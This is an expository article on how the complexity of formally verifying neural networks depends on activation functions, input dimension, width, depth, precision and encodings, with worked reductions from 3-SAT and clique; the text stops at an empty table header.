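# How the Complexity of Neural Network Verification Depends on Combinations of Architectural Features

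## What it means to verify a network, and how difficulty is measured

Neural network verification is the problem of deciding, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, whether a network meets a stated requirement on every allowed input. This includes inputs that nobody has tested, so a test on a million images, which gives evidence only about those images, is not enough. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and researchers pursue it mainly because networks are now used in cars, clinics and banks. The difficulty of verification varies enormously with the network's architecture, from cases where a computer can always decide quickly to those where no program can decide every case, however long it runs.

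Before a network can be verified, someone has to state the requirement mathematically, and often nobody can. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives the example of an animal classifier. Nobody can formally define "this picture shows a dog", and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other requirements are easier to state, such as robustness (a small change to an image should not change its label) and fairness (a network that scores loan applicants should ignore sensitive features such as sex).

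### The verification query

A feedforward network is a stack of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bollig defines a layer by a matrix A of weights, a vector b of biases and an activation function f; the layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). The inner part, Ax + b, is an affine map, meaning that each entry of its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The activation function adds the nonlinearity. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z).

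Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

$$|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

The network's hidden layer has two neurons, with weights 1 and −1 and no biases, and its output layer adds their results. The question is whether the output can exceed 0.5 when the input x is between −1 and 1. It can, because at x = 0.75 the first neuron gives 0.75 and the second gives 0, so the output is 0.75.

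Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, state the general problem. An instance consists of a network, an input specification and an output specification, each specification being a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. The question is whether some input satisfies the first specification while the network's output satisfies the second. This is the verification query, also known as reachability. When the output specification describes bad outputs, "yes" means that the network has a fault. In the example the input specification is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output specification is y > 0.5. (The strict inequality is a small liberty, since Sälzer and Lange allow only ≤ and ≥. It does not affect the difficulty.)

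Robustness fits this form. Suppose the little network labels x "large" when its output exceeds 0.5 and "small" otherwise, and take the data point 0.4, which is "small". To check whether the label survives every change of up to 0.05, we let the allowed inputs run from 0.35 to 0.45 and count outputs above 0.5 as bad. The answer to the query is no, so the label is robust. If changes of up to 0.2 are allowed, the input can be 0.55, and the label flips. A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs and picks the class with the largest, so the label changes if any of the nine other outputs exceeds the correct one. The specifications can express "and" but not "or", so each of the nine needs its own query. Fairness compares two runs of a network. One way to check it is to put two copies side by side, give them inputs that differ only in the sensitive feature, and ask whether their outputs can differ.

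A "yes" and a "no" need different kinds of evidence. The number 0.75 is enough to prove a "yes" to the original query, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving that the output cannot exceed 1.5 requires an argument about the whole interval, because no single input can show it. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Safety for all inputs is the complement of the query, meaning that it holds exactly when the query's answer is "no", so safety is in coNP when the query is in NP.

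The distinction makes no difference to a complete verifier, a program that always ends with a correct yes or no, because it can decide either problem by deciding the other and flipping the answer. But it matters to people who want to see the evidence, because if NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, a coNP-complete safety problem must include safe networks that have no short proof of safety.

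### The complexity ladder

Complexity theory measures how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Here, the size is the number of symbols needed to write down the network and the specifications. Polynomial growth means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of size 100, the cube of the size is a million, while 2 to the power 100 is about 10 to the power 30. In this table, each class from NP down to EXPSPACE includes all the problems in the rows above it. The undecidable problems in the last row are outside all of these classes.

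| Class | What its problems need | Does a complete problem have a polynomial algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Yes |
| NP | A certificate for every "yes", checkable in polynomial time | Open |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Open |
| EXP | Exponential time | No (proved) |
| NEXP | A certificate for every "yes", possibly exponentially long, checkable in exponential time | No (proved) |
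| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory | No (proved) |
| Undecidable problems | More than any algorithm can supply | No algorithm of any kind |

Theorists place a problem on the ladder by comparing it with others. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast program for B therefore gives a fast program for A, so B is at least as hard as A. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Similar problems include planning a shortest tour, colouring a map with three colours, and finding values that make a Boolean formula true. These problems and tens of thousands of others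 reduce to one another, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The verification query for ReLU networks is NP-complete. To prove that verification is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into a verification query. Translating in the other direction, from networks to Boolean formulas, shows only that the problem for formulas is at least as hard as verification.

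Reductions can prove undecidability in the same way. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If such a decider existed, one could write a program that applies it to its own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts, which is a contradiction. Suppose a translation turns each program into a network of some class, and the network has a bad output exactly when the program halts. A complete verifier for that class would decide halting, so none exists.

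### Which separations are proved

Turing's argument also works for programs with a time limit, and Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used it in 1965 to prove that programs can solve more problems when given more time. The argument uses a program D that takes the text of any program p, runs p on that text for exponentially many steps, and returns the opposite of p's answer. D needs only exponential time. But no polynomial-time program can give the same answer as D on every input, because the two would give opposite answers on that program's own text (padded, if necessary, so that the program finishes within the exponential limit). So EXP contains problems outside P. Since NEXP and EXPSPACE both include EXP, a problem that is hard for any of the three has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Similar theorems separate NP from NEXP, and PSPACE from EXPSPACE.

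Lower down, the separations are assumptions. No one has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, still counted P versus NP as open and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". But Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, feels that a proof is "not far", according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%. Anthropic and OpenAI did prove an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November 2026, but it concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so the result does not separate P from NP.

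A stronger assumption did fall. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the question whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula whose clauses have three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as a polynomial multiplied by

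$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where the exponent grows a little more slowly than n. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a later and simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

Any lower bound on verification time that assumes ETH has therefore lost its premise. The bound may still be true, but it needs a new proof. NP-hardness results never depended on ETH, so they still stand. The new algorithm also doesn't make verifiers any faster. Fortnow notes that it doesn't help with many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and translating a network query would probably have the same problem. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's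 algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### Networks that read sequences

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, but recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models, take sequences of any length. For them, the basic question is whether the network accepts at least one input sequence. This is called satisfiability, or non-emptiness.

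The absolute-value network can be extended to read a sequence of symbols, each 1 or −1. Its state h starts at 0, and each symbol x replaces h with |h + x|. The network accepts a sequence if the final state exceeds 2. The state is 1 after one symbol and 0 or 2 after two, so the network accepts no sequence of length one or two. It accepts the sequence 1, 1, 1, which brings the state to 3.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows how an ordinary requirement becomes a satisfiability question. Suppose a transformer should accept only sequences in which every key is immediately followed by a suitable value. To verify this, one looks for a sequence that breaks the pattern but that the transformer still accepts. If there is none, the requirement holds. In plain satisfiability, the only condition on the sequence is that the transformer accepts it, so a hardness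 result for this problem carries over to richer verification tasks.

Satisfiability can be undecidable because input sequences can be arbitrarily long. A program can try the sequences in order of length, and it will eventually find one that the network accepts if any exists. If none exists, the search never stops and never proves that the network accepts nothing. When satisfiability is undecidable for a class of networks, no algorithm can correctly answer the question for every network in the class. Sälzer and colleagues point out that incomplete verifiers, which may answer "unknown", are still possible.

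### Encodings and precision

Limiting the length makes the search finite, but the problem's complexity then depends on how the limit is written. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 digits in binary and a million in unary (tally marks). Complexity is measured relative to the size of the input, so an algorithm whose number of steps is proportional to the limit takes linear time if the limit is in unary and exponential time if it is in binary. Sälzer and colleagues prove that, for the same broad class of transformers, satisfiability up to a given length is NP-complete with a unary limit and NEXP-complete with a binary one. An accepted sequence within a unary limit is no longer than the problem description, so it serves as a short certificate, whereas with a binary limit even the shortest accepted sequence may be exponentially longer than the description. Network weights also need a convention, and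 Bollig uses the usual one, writing each weight as a fraction with its numerator and denominator in binary.

The numbers inside the computation raise a separate question, that of precision, and the literature uses three settings.

Exact arithmetic works with rational or real numbers and never rounds, so a value can need very many digits. For example, halving 1 a thousand times gives a number with a thousand binary digits after the point. A network that runs for many steps can therefore use a single value as a large memory.

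Under log precision, the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length. The network uses about 10c bits per value for a sequence of 1,000 symbols and about 20c for 1,000,000 symbols, where c is a constant. This is little memory, but enough to store a position in the sequence.

Quantised networks use fixed precision, which gives every value a set number of bits regardless of input length. With b bits there are $2^b$ different values, so 8 bits allow 256. Results that fall between these values are rounded, and results that are too large either stay at the maximum (saturation) or wrap around to the other end of the range.

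Precision can change the answer to a query as well as how hard it is to answer. For example, the network that computes |x| can produce an output strictly between 0.5 and 1 in exact arithmetic, such as 0.75, but not if the only available numbers are multiples of 0.5. Likewise, if the state of the sequence network saturates at 2, it never exceeds 2, so the network accepts nothing. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the version that runs on a chip.

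### Comparing architectures

To find out what a feature contributes, one changes that feature, holds the rest of the network and the specification fixed, and sees whether the problem moves to another complexity class. The transformer results of Sälzer and colleagues allow such a comparison for numerical precision. For the class of transformers they study, satisfiability is undecidable in exact arithmetic and under log precision, but decidable under fixed precision. When one theorem has a unary limit and another a binary limit, a difference in complexity may come from the notation rather than the architecture. A move from NP-complete to NEXP-complete is a proven increase in difficulty, but a move from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete is an increase only if NP and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved.

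Two features interact when together they move a problem into a higher complexity class, although neither does so alone. Showing this requires four results on the same problem: one with neither feature, one with each feature separately, and one with both. If one of the single-feature results is missing, that feature alone may be responsible for the increase.

All these classifications concern the worst case within a class of networks. The network that computes |x| is easy to verify, even though it belongs to a class whose verification query is NP-complete. Hardness means that no efficient algorithm handles every network in the class (for NP-hardness, assuming that P differs from NP), and the difficult networks may be artificial ones built to encode a Boolean formula. Fortnow notes more generally that even if P and NP differ, solvers may work well on the problems people care about, and that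 even if they are equal, the algorithm may be too slow to use. A polynomial-time algorithm for a whole class, by contrast, covers every network in it, including whichever one training produces.

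## Feedforward networks with ReLU activations

A feedforward network without activation functions is easy to verify at any depth, because its layers collapse into one. Two affine layers in a row compute

$$A_2(A_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)x + (A_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which is again an affine map, and the same goes for twenty layers. Since the specifications are linear inequalities, the whole query becomes a linear program: a list of linear equations and inequalities, with the question of whether some real numbers satisfy them all. Algorithms for linear programs run in polynomial time. But a network of this kind can't do much. It cannot even compute |x|, whose graph bends at zero. ReLU supplies the bends, and with them the query becomes NP-complete.

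### Activation patterns

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum plus bias is positive and off when negative. At zero, either label applies. An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and off. Fixing the pattern replaces each ReLU with the identity if it is on or the constant zero if it is off, which makes the network affine.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this to prove that the query is in NP:

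1. Guess an activation pattern, with one bit for each ReLU neuron.
2. For each neuron guessed to be on, require that its sum is at least zero and that its output equals the sum. For each neuron guessed to be off, require that its sum is at most zero and that its output is zero.
3. Add the inequalities from the two specifications and solve the resulting linear program.

If a bad input exists, the program built from its pattern has a solution. Conversely, any solution describes a real run of the network, because the inequalities in step 2 force every neuron into its guessed state. The pattern is therefore a certificate for a "yes" answer, and its length equals the number of ReLU neurons.

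The network |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) has two ReLU neurons and so four activation patterns. For inputs between −1 and 1, these patterns give the following linear programs.

| relu(x) | relu(−x) | Inputs that fit | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is enough to confirm that the output can exceed 0.5. Confirming from the table that it cannot exceed 1.5 requires checking all four rows, and the table for a network with k ReLU neurons has $2^k$ rows.

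If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, answering the query takes polynomial time, regardless of how many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons rather than from the choice of an input.

The method also works for other piecewise linear activations, because one can guess which linear piece each neuron uses. Sälzer and Lange pointed out in 2022 that this covers convolutional networks, since their convolution and pooling layers are piecewise linear too. The specification can also contain an "or", because one can guess which alternative holds. The nine robustness queries for a ten-class classifier can therefore be combined into a single query that is still in NP.

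### The reduction from 3-SAT

To prove that the query is NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange translate a 3-SAT formula into a network built from small parts called gadgets. Each Boolean variable X becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so its value is x or 1 − x. For a clause, let s be the sum of its three literals. The clause gadget, in the form given by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, is

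$$\mathrm{relu}(s) - \mathrm{relu}(s-1).$$

For the clause "X or not Y or Z", s = x + (1 − y) + z. If X and Z are false and Y is true, all three literals are 0, so s = 0 and the gadget gives 0. If X becomes true, then s = 1 and the gadget gives 1 − 0 = 1. If all three literals are true, then s = 3 and the gadget gives 3 − 2 = 1. The second term keeps the result at 1 when more than one literal is true.

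For a formula with m clauses, the conjunction gadget adds the clause values, subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if every clause value is 1, and 0 if any clause value is 0.

The translation assumes that every input is 0 or 1, and it can fail for fractional inputs. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot enforce this assumption, because any such list that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between. For example, negating some, all or none of X, Y and Z gives eight different clauses, which cannot all be satisfied because every assignment makes one of them false. But if all three inputs are 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, every s is 1.5, and every clause gadget gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the network's output would wrongly indicate that the formula is satisfied.

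So the network needs a test for each input:

$$\mathrm{relu}\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) + \mathrm{relu}\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12.$$

This is the distance between x and 1/2, minus 1/2. It is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network outputs all the tests and the value of the conjunction, and the output specification requires every test to be 0 and the conjunction to be 1. Some input meets the specification exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The network's size is roughly proportional to the formula's, so the translation is fast enough for a reduction.

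### The claim of 2017 and its repair

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed NP-completeness before this proof, in an appendix to *Reluplex*, which presents a verifier of the same name. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to ReLU constraints. It lets neurons violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary.

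Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about $10^{90}$ activation patterns. Reluplex still proved several properties, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but found that the search could ignore many of the neurons.

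The appendix had a flaw in each half of the proof. The argument for membership in NP used the bad input itself as the certificate and checked it by running the network and looking at the output. But a certificate has to be short, and a real number can have any number of digits. Katz and colleagues gave no argument that whenever a bad input exists, one with few digits also exists.

The flaw on the hardness side was in the test for Boolean inputs, which was

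$$\mathrm{relu}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{relu}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$$

for a small constant ε. According to the appendix, this lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = 2ε both terms are zero, so the input passes. In fact, every x between 0 and 1 passes, including 1/2, and the eight-clause formula above would get a "yes".

Sälzer and Lange never doubted the claim, and in 2021 they repaired both the membership proof and the reduction, using the activation patterns and the new test. Katz and colleagues corrected the reduction differently in an extended version that year but left the gap in the membership proof. Sälzer and Lange filled that gap too in 2022. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program. Every faulty network therefore has a bad input short enough for the 2017 certificate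 to work.

### Hardness in very small networks

One might hope that hardness requires deep networks or contrived specifications. It doesn't. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, using specifications that bound each input and output separately. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{relu}\left(\tfrac12 - x_i\right) + \mathrm{relu}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right)\right] - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{relu}(1 - s_j),$$

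where $s_j$ is the sum of the literals in clause j. The query asks whether y can equal n/2 when every input is between 0 and 1. Each bracket is at most 1/2 and reaches that value only at 0 or 1. Each false clause subtracts 1. So y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The single output does the work of all the separate tests, and the hidden layer has just 2n + m neurons.

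For any fixed positive rational numbers c and d, the query remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. This is a separate theorem whose construction has eight layers and several outputs, so it does not show that three weight values are enough for hardness in a network with one hidden layer. Noise in the weights does not make exact verification easy either, according to the title of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

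Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that proving safety for networks with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set, such as a ball of any radius. The hardness therefore does not come from a particular choice of such an input set either.

For ReLU networks as a class, checking robustness to small input changes is no easier than checking robustness to large ones. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny ball around zero is as hard to check as the whole space. Adding biases can move the ball away from zero. For any one network, a smaller ball usually makes checking easier because fewer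 neurons switch between active and inactive inside it.

### Networks with few inputs

The reductions from 3-SAT use one input for every Boolean variable, so they need networks with many inputs. A controller that reads a handful of sensors has few. If the number of inputs is small, most activation patterns cannot occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes cut the space into at most

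$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions, and the pattern is the same throughout each region. A hundred neurons with two inputs produce at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 patterns, compared with the $2^{100}$ that one could write down.

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) turn this into an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. They fix the number d of inputs, the number of outputs and both specifications, and vary only the number n of hidden neurons. The algorithm lists the regions and solves linear programs in each. Its running time grows like $n^{d+2}/d!$ multiplied by the time to solve a linear program, so it is polynomial in n but exponential in d. They also prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take minimums and maximums of affine functions, and neither result relies on unproved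 assumptions.

With more hidden layers, one can repeat the cutting. Inside a region of the first layer, the sums in the second layer are affine functions of the input, so the second layer's neurons cut that region with n more hyperplanes. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that this takes

$$n^{hd} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(N)$$

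time for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each. N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the specifications. If d and h are fixed, this is polynomial, and the specifications and the number of outputs may grow.

A polynomial running time can still be impractical when d is in the exponent. A running time of $f(d) \cdot N^c$, where c is a constant and f can be any function, however fast it grows, would be much better because the number of inputs would affect only the factor $f(d)$. Theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable.

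Verification is closely related to injectivity, the problem of deciding whether a ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. Injectivity is coNP-complete for a single layer, so in general it is about as hard as verification. But Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm that runs in $(d+1)^d$ steps times a polynomial in the input size, where $d$ is the layer's input dimension. At each stage, the algorithm finds at most $d+1$ neurons, at least one of which must be on in the region it is looking for, and it never has to make more than $d$ such choices in a row. For $d = 5$, the factor $(d+1)^d$ is 7,776, regardless of the number of neurons in the layer.

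Verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove this by a reduction from a version of the clique problem in which people are divided into k sets and the task is to find a group of mutual friends with one person from each set. The reduction assigns each person a number from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. If the sets are {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21}, the network has three inputs, one for the person chosen from each set.

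The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1. Each input has a spike at every number in its set, and each pair of inputs has a spike wherever their sum equals the sum of two friends' numbers. For example, if persons 1 and 4 are friends, there is a spike where the first two inputs add up to 5, a sum that no other pair of people has. Three mutual friends produce three spikes for the people and three for the friendships, so the output reaches 6. If no such trio exists, the output never exceeds 5. Each spike takes three ReLU neurons, and all of them fit into one hidden layer.

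The network has k inputs regardless of the number of people, so a verifier that runs in $f(d) \cdot N^c$ time would find cliques in $f(k)$ times polynomial time. The clique problem is hard for W[1], the lowest in a hierarchy of classes that theorists believe contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. If W[1] does contain such problems, no $f(d) \cdot N^c$ verifier exists for networks with one hidden layer. This assumption is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP. With h hidden layers, the verification query is W[h]-hard because the extra layers can evaluate more deeply nested formulas.

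Even estimating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard, and it is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs, because any such estimate would show whether the maximum is above zero.

Froese and colleagues also derived a sharper bound from the exponential time hypothesis. If the hypothesis held, no algorithm could run in $f(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$ time, so listing the regions would be essentially optimal. Since the hypothesis turned out to be false, the theorem no longer rules out an exponent that grows like the square root of d. The W[1]-hardness is unaffected because its proof doesn't use the hypothesis. However, the assumption about W[1] has lost some support, because the hypothesis would have implied it.

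Froese and colleagues show that the query is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if neither the number of layers nor their width is limited. Depth can make up for the missing inputs because a layer can fold an interval in half, mapping each half onto the whole interval, and each further fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the network's function. Ten folds, using two neurons each, produce 1,024 pieces.

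Verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard even with one hidden layer if the number of inputs is unbounded, or with one input if the number of layers is unbounded. Bounding both makes it solvable in polynomial time, but this is useful only when the bounds are small. With five inputs and layers of 100 neurons, the factor $n^{hd}$ is $10^{10}$ for one hidden layer and $10^{30}$ for three.

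## Narrow networks and the roles of width and depth

The reduction from 3-SAT in the previous section gives every Boolean variable its own input and its own neurons. Sälzer and Lange keep the number of layers fixed, so a longer formula makes their networks wider. This leaves open whether narrow networks, with a small fixed number of neurons per layer, are easy to verify regardless of depth.

Hardness results for networks with a single input do not settle whether verification is hard for narrow networks. Froese and colleagues store several numbers as the base-n digits of one input, but each layer then needs about 2n neurons to read a digit, so width grows with n. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also proves NP-hardness for networks with one input and one output, but its lemma does not bound the width.

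Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, answer most of the question. They ask whether a network with one real input between 0 and 1, one output and any number of layers can output exactly 0. In one version of the problem the input can be any number in the interval, and in the other it must be one of $2^n$ numbers, each of which encodes a truth assignment to n variables.

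| Neurons per hidden layer | Encodings only | Any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Extra width never makes the problem easier, because one can pad a narrow network with neurons whose weights are all zero. The right-hand column is the ordinary verification query. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot single out the encodings, so the middle column is mainly a step towards the right-hand one. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard at width 2.

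### Why width 1 is easy

A layer with a single neuron turns a number h into relu(ah + b). As h grows, the output never falls if a is positive and never rises if a is negative. The output of a chain of such layers also either never falls or never rises as the input grows, so the whole network computes a monotone function. Each layer adds at most two bends, and a network with L layers has at most 2L + 2 straight pieces.

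A program can compute all these pieces in polynomial time. Since the function is monotone, the inputs that give output 0, if any, form a single interval, so the program only has to check whether this interval contains an allowed input. If only encodings are allowed, it searches the interval digit by digit.

The argument fails with two neurons per layer, because each layer can then fold an interval and double the number of pieces. Any method that lists the pieces can therefore take time exponential in the depth. This does not prove that the query is hard, because a function with exponentially many pieces can still be regular enough to analyse quickly.

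### A truth assignment in one number

With only three or four neurons per layer, the network cannot keep a neuron for each variable, so a single number has to carry the whole assignment. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If X is true, Y is false and Z is true, the digits after the point are 1, 3, 1, and the input is

$$x = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{64} = \frac{29}{64}.$$

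Binary digits would be more economical, but a ReLU network cannot read them. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. No encoding lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function can use that gap to climb from one digit to the other:

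$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = \min(3, \max(1, 8x - 3)).$$

This function equals 1 up to x = 1/2 and 3 from x = 3/4 onwards. Computing 4x − lead(x) removes the first digit and shifts the others up one place. Starting from 29/64, the network extracts 1, leaving 13/16, then 3, leaving 1/4, and then 1, leaving 0.

To evaluate a formula, the network carries two numbers from layer to layer: the assignment x and a record p, which starts at 0. It handles the clauses one after another:

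1. It replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. This puts a 3 at the front of p's base-4 digits and pushes the older digits one place to the right.
2. It reads the digits of x in turn. The first digit that makes the clause true triggers a subtraction of 3/4 from p, which changes the new 3 into a 0.
3. It appends each digit that it has read to the end of x. After n digits, x is back to its original value and ready for the next clause.

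For the assignment above, the clause "X or not Y or Z" is true, so p rises to 3/4 and drops back to 0. If the next clause is "not X or Y or not Z", which is false, p rises to 3/4 and stays there. At the end, p has a 3 for every false clause and a 0 for every true one, so it equals 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

Two neurons hold x and p, and a third does the intermediate arithmetic. The number of layers is roughly proportional to mn for a formula with m clauses and n variables. This construction proves that the problem is NP-hard at width 3 when inputs are restricted to encodings. The restricted problem is also in NP, since the n digits of a suitable input are a certificate.

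### The fractal gadget

Almost no number between 0 and 1 is an encoding, and the network can give the wrong output at inputs that aren't. For the contradictory formula "X and not X", it outputs 3/4 and 3/16 at the two encodings, 1/4 and 3/4. But at x = 67/128 it outputs 0, as if the formula were satisfiable. The first clause reads a digit slightly above 1, close enough to "true" to make p drop to 0. The arithmetic also corrupts x, and the second clause then reads X as false.

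*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that no layers added at the start can fix this by moving each input to a nearby encoding. Such layers would compute a continuous function, and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval or a single point. Since there are gaps between the encodings, a continuous function that maps the whole interval into them must send every input to the same encoding.

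The network can, however, test its input. The test uses the function

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \text{if } \tfrac14 \le x < \tfrac12, \\ 4x - 3 & \text{if } \tfrac34 \le x \le 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the first digit of x is 1 or 3, F removes it. Otherwise F(x) = 1, and applying F again leaves the result at 1 because F(1) = 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly when x is an encoding with n digits. For example, 29/64 goes to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0, while 3/8, whose digits are 1 and 2, goes to 1/2 and then 1.

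One application of F gives 0 at 1/4 and 3/4. Two applications give 0 at 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16, and each further application replaces every point with two. Because the points repeat the same pattern at ever smaller scales, the test fits into a narrow network, in which n copies of one small block, with two neurons per layer, pick out $2^n$ points.

F jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4, so a ReLU network cannot compute it exactly. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over a short interval of length ε, which creates false zeros. For example, when n = 2, the input 1/4 − ε/4 goes to 1/4 and then to 0, although it is not a two-digit encoding.

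Every false zero provably lies within ε of a shorter encoding, in this case 1/4, which has only the digit 1. A separate filter fills in the missing digits with 1s, turning 1/4 − ε/4 into 5/16, the encoding of "true, true". So the gadget rejects inputs far from any encoding, full-length or shorter, and the filter repairs those close to a shorter one.

The repair is not always exact. The filter turns 3/4 − ε/4 into 13/16 − ε/2 instead of 13/16, and the later layers can magnify that small error enormously. Removing a digit multiplies any error in x by 4, and the network removes mn digits in all. The proof allows for growth by a factor of $4^{2mn}$ in the clause layers alone, which is about $10^{240}$ for 10 variables and 20 clauses. To keep the final error below 1/16, Bournez and colleagues choose

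$$\varepsilon = 4^{-(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)}.$$

For the same formula this is $4^{-842}$. Writing it down takes fewer than 2,000 bits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. But the steep lines have slopes of about $2^{1684}$, which exceeds the largest standard 64-bit floating-point number, about $2^{1024}$, so the proof depends on exact arithmetic.

A fourth neuron carries the result of the test past the clause layers. Further layers count the 3s in p, and the final output is the number of false clauses plus the result of the test. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 at the encoding of a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at least 1/2 at every input from 0 to 1. Width 3 leaves no room for the fourth neuron. Using the test result as the starting value of p would remove the need for it, but the construction then fails for some inputs,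 so that case remains open.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* confirms NP-completeness at width 4 with a different proof. The networks in its construction have four inputs and simulate a Turing machine step by step, with one neuron that flags invalid digits. The same construction gives undecidability when a narrow block repeats an unbounded number of times. A related construction gives NP-completeness at width 6 for smooth activations, provided the query allows a small tolerance.

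### Counting and approximation

Counting the 3s in p also gives a width-3 network whose output at each encoding is the number of clauses the assignment leaves false. Many questions about 3-SAT then become questions about narrow networks. In this table, η is any small positive constant.

| Question | Complexity | Width, encodings only | Width, any input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
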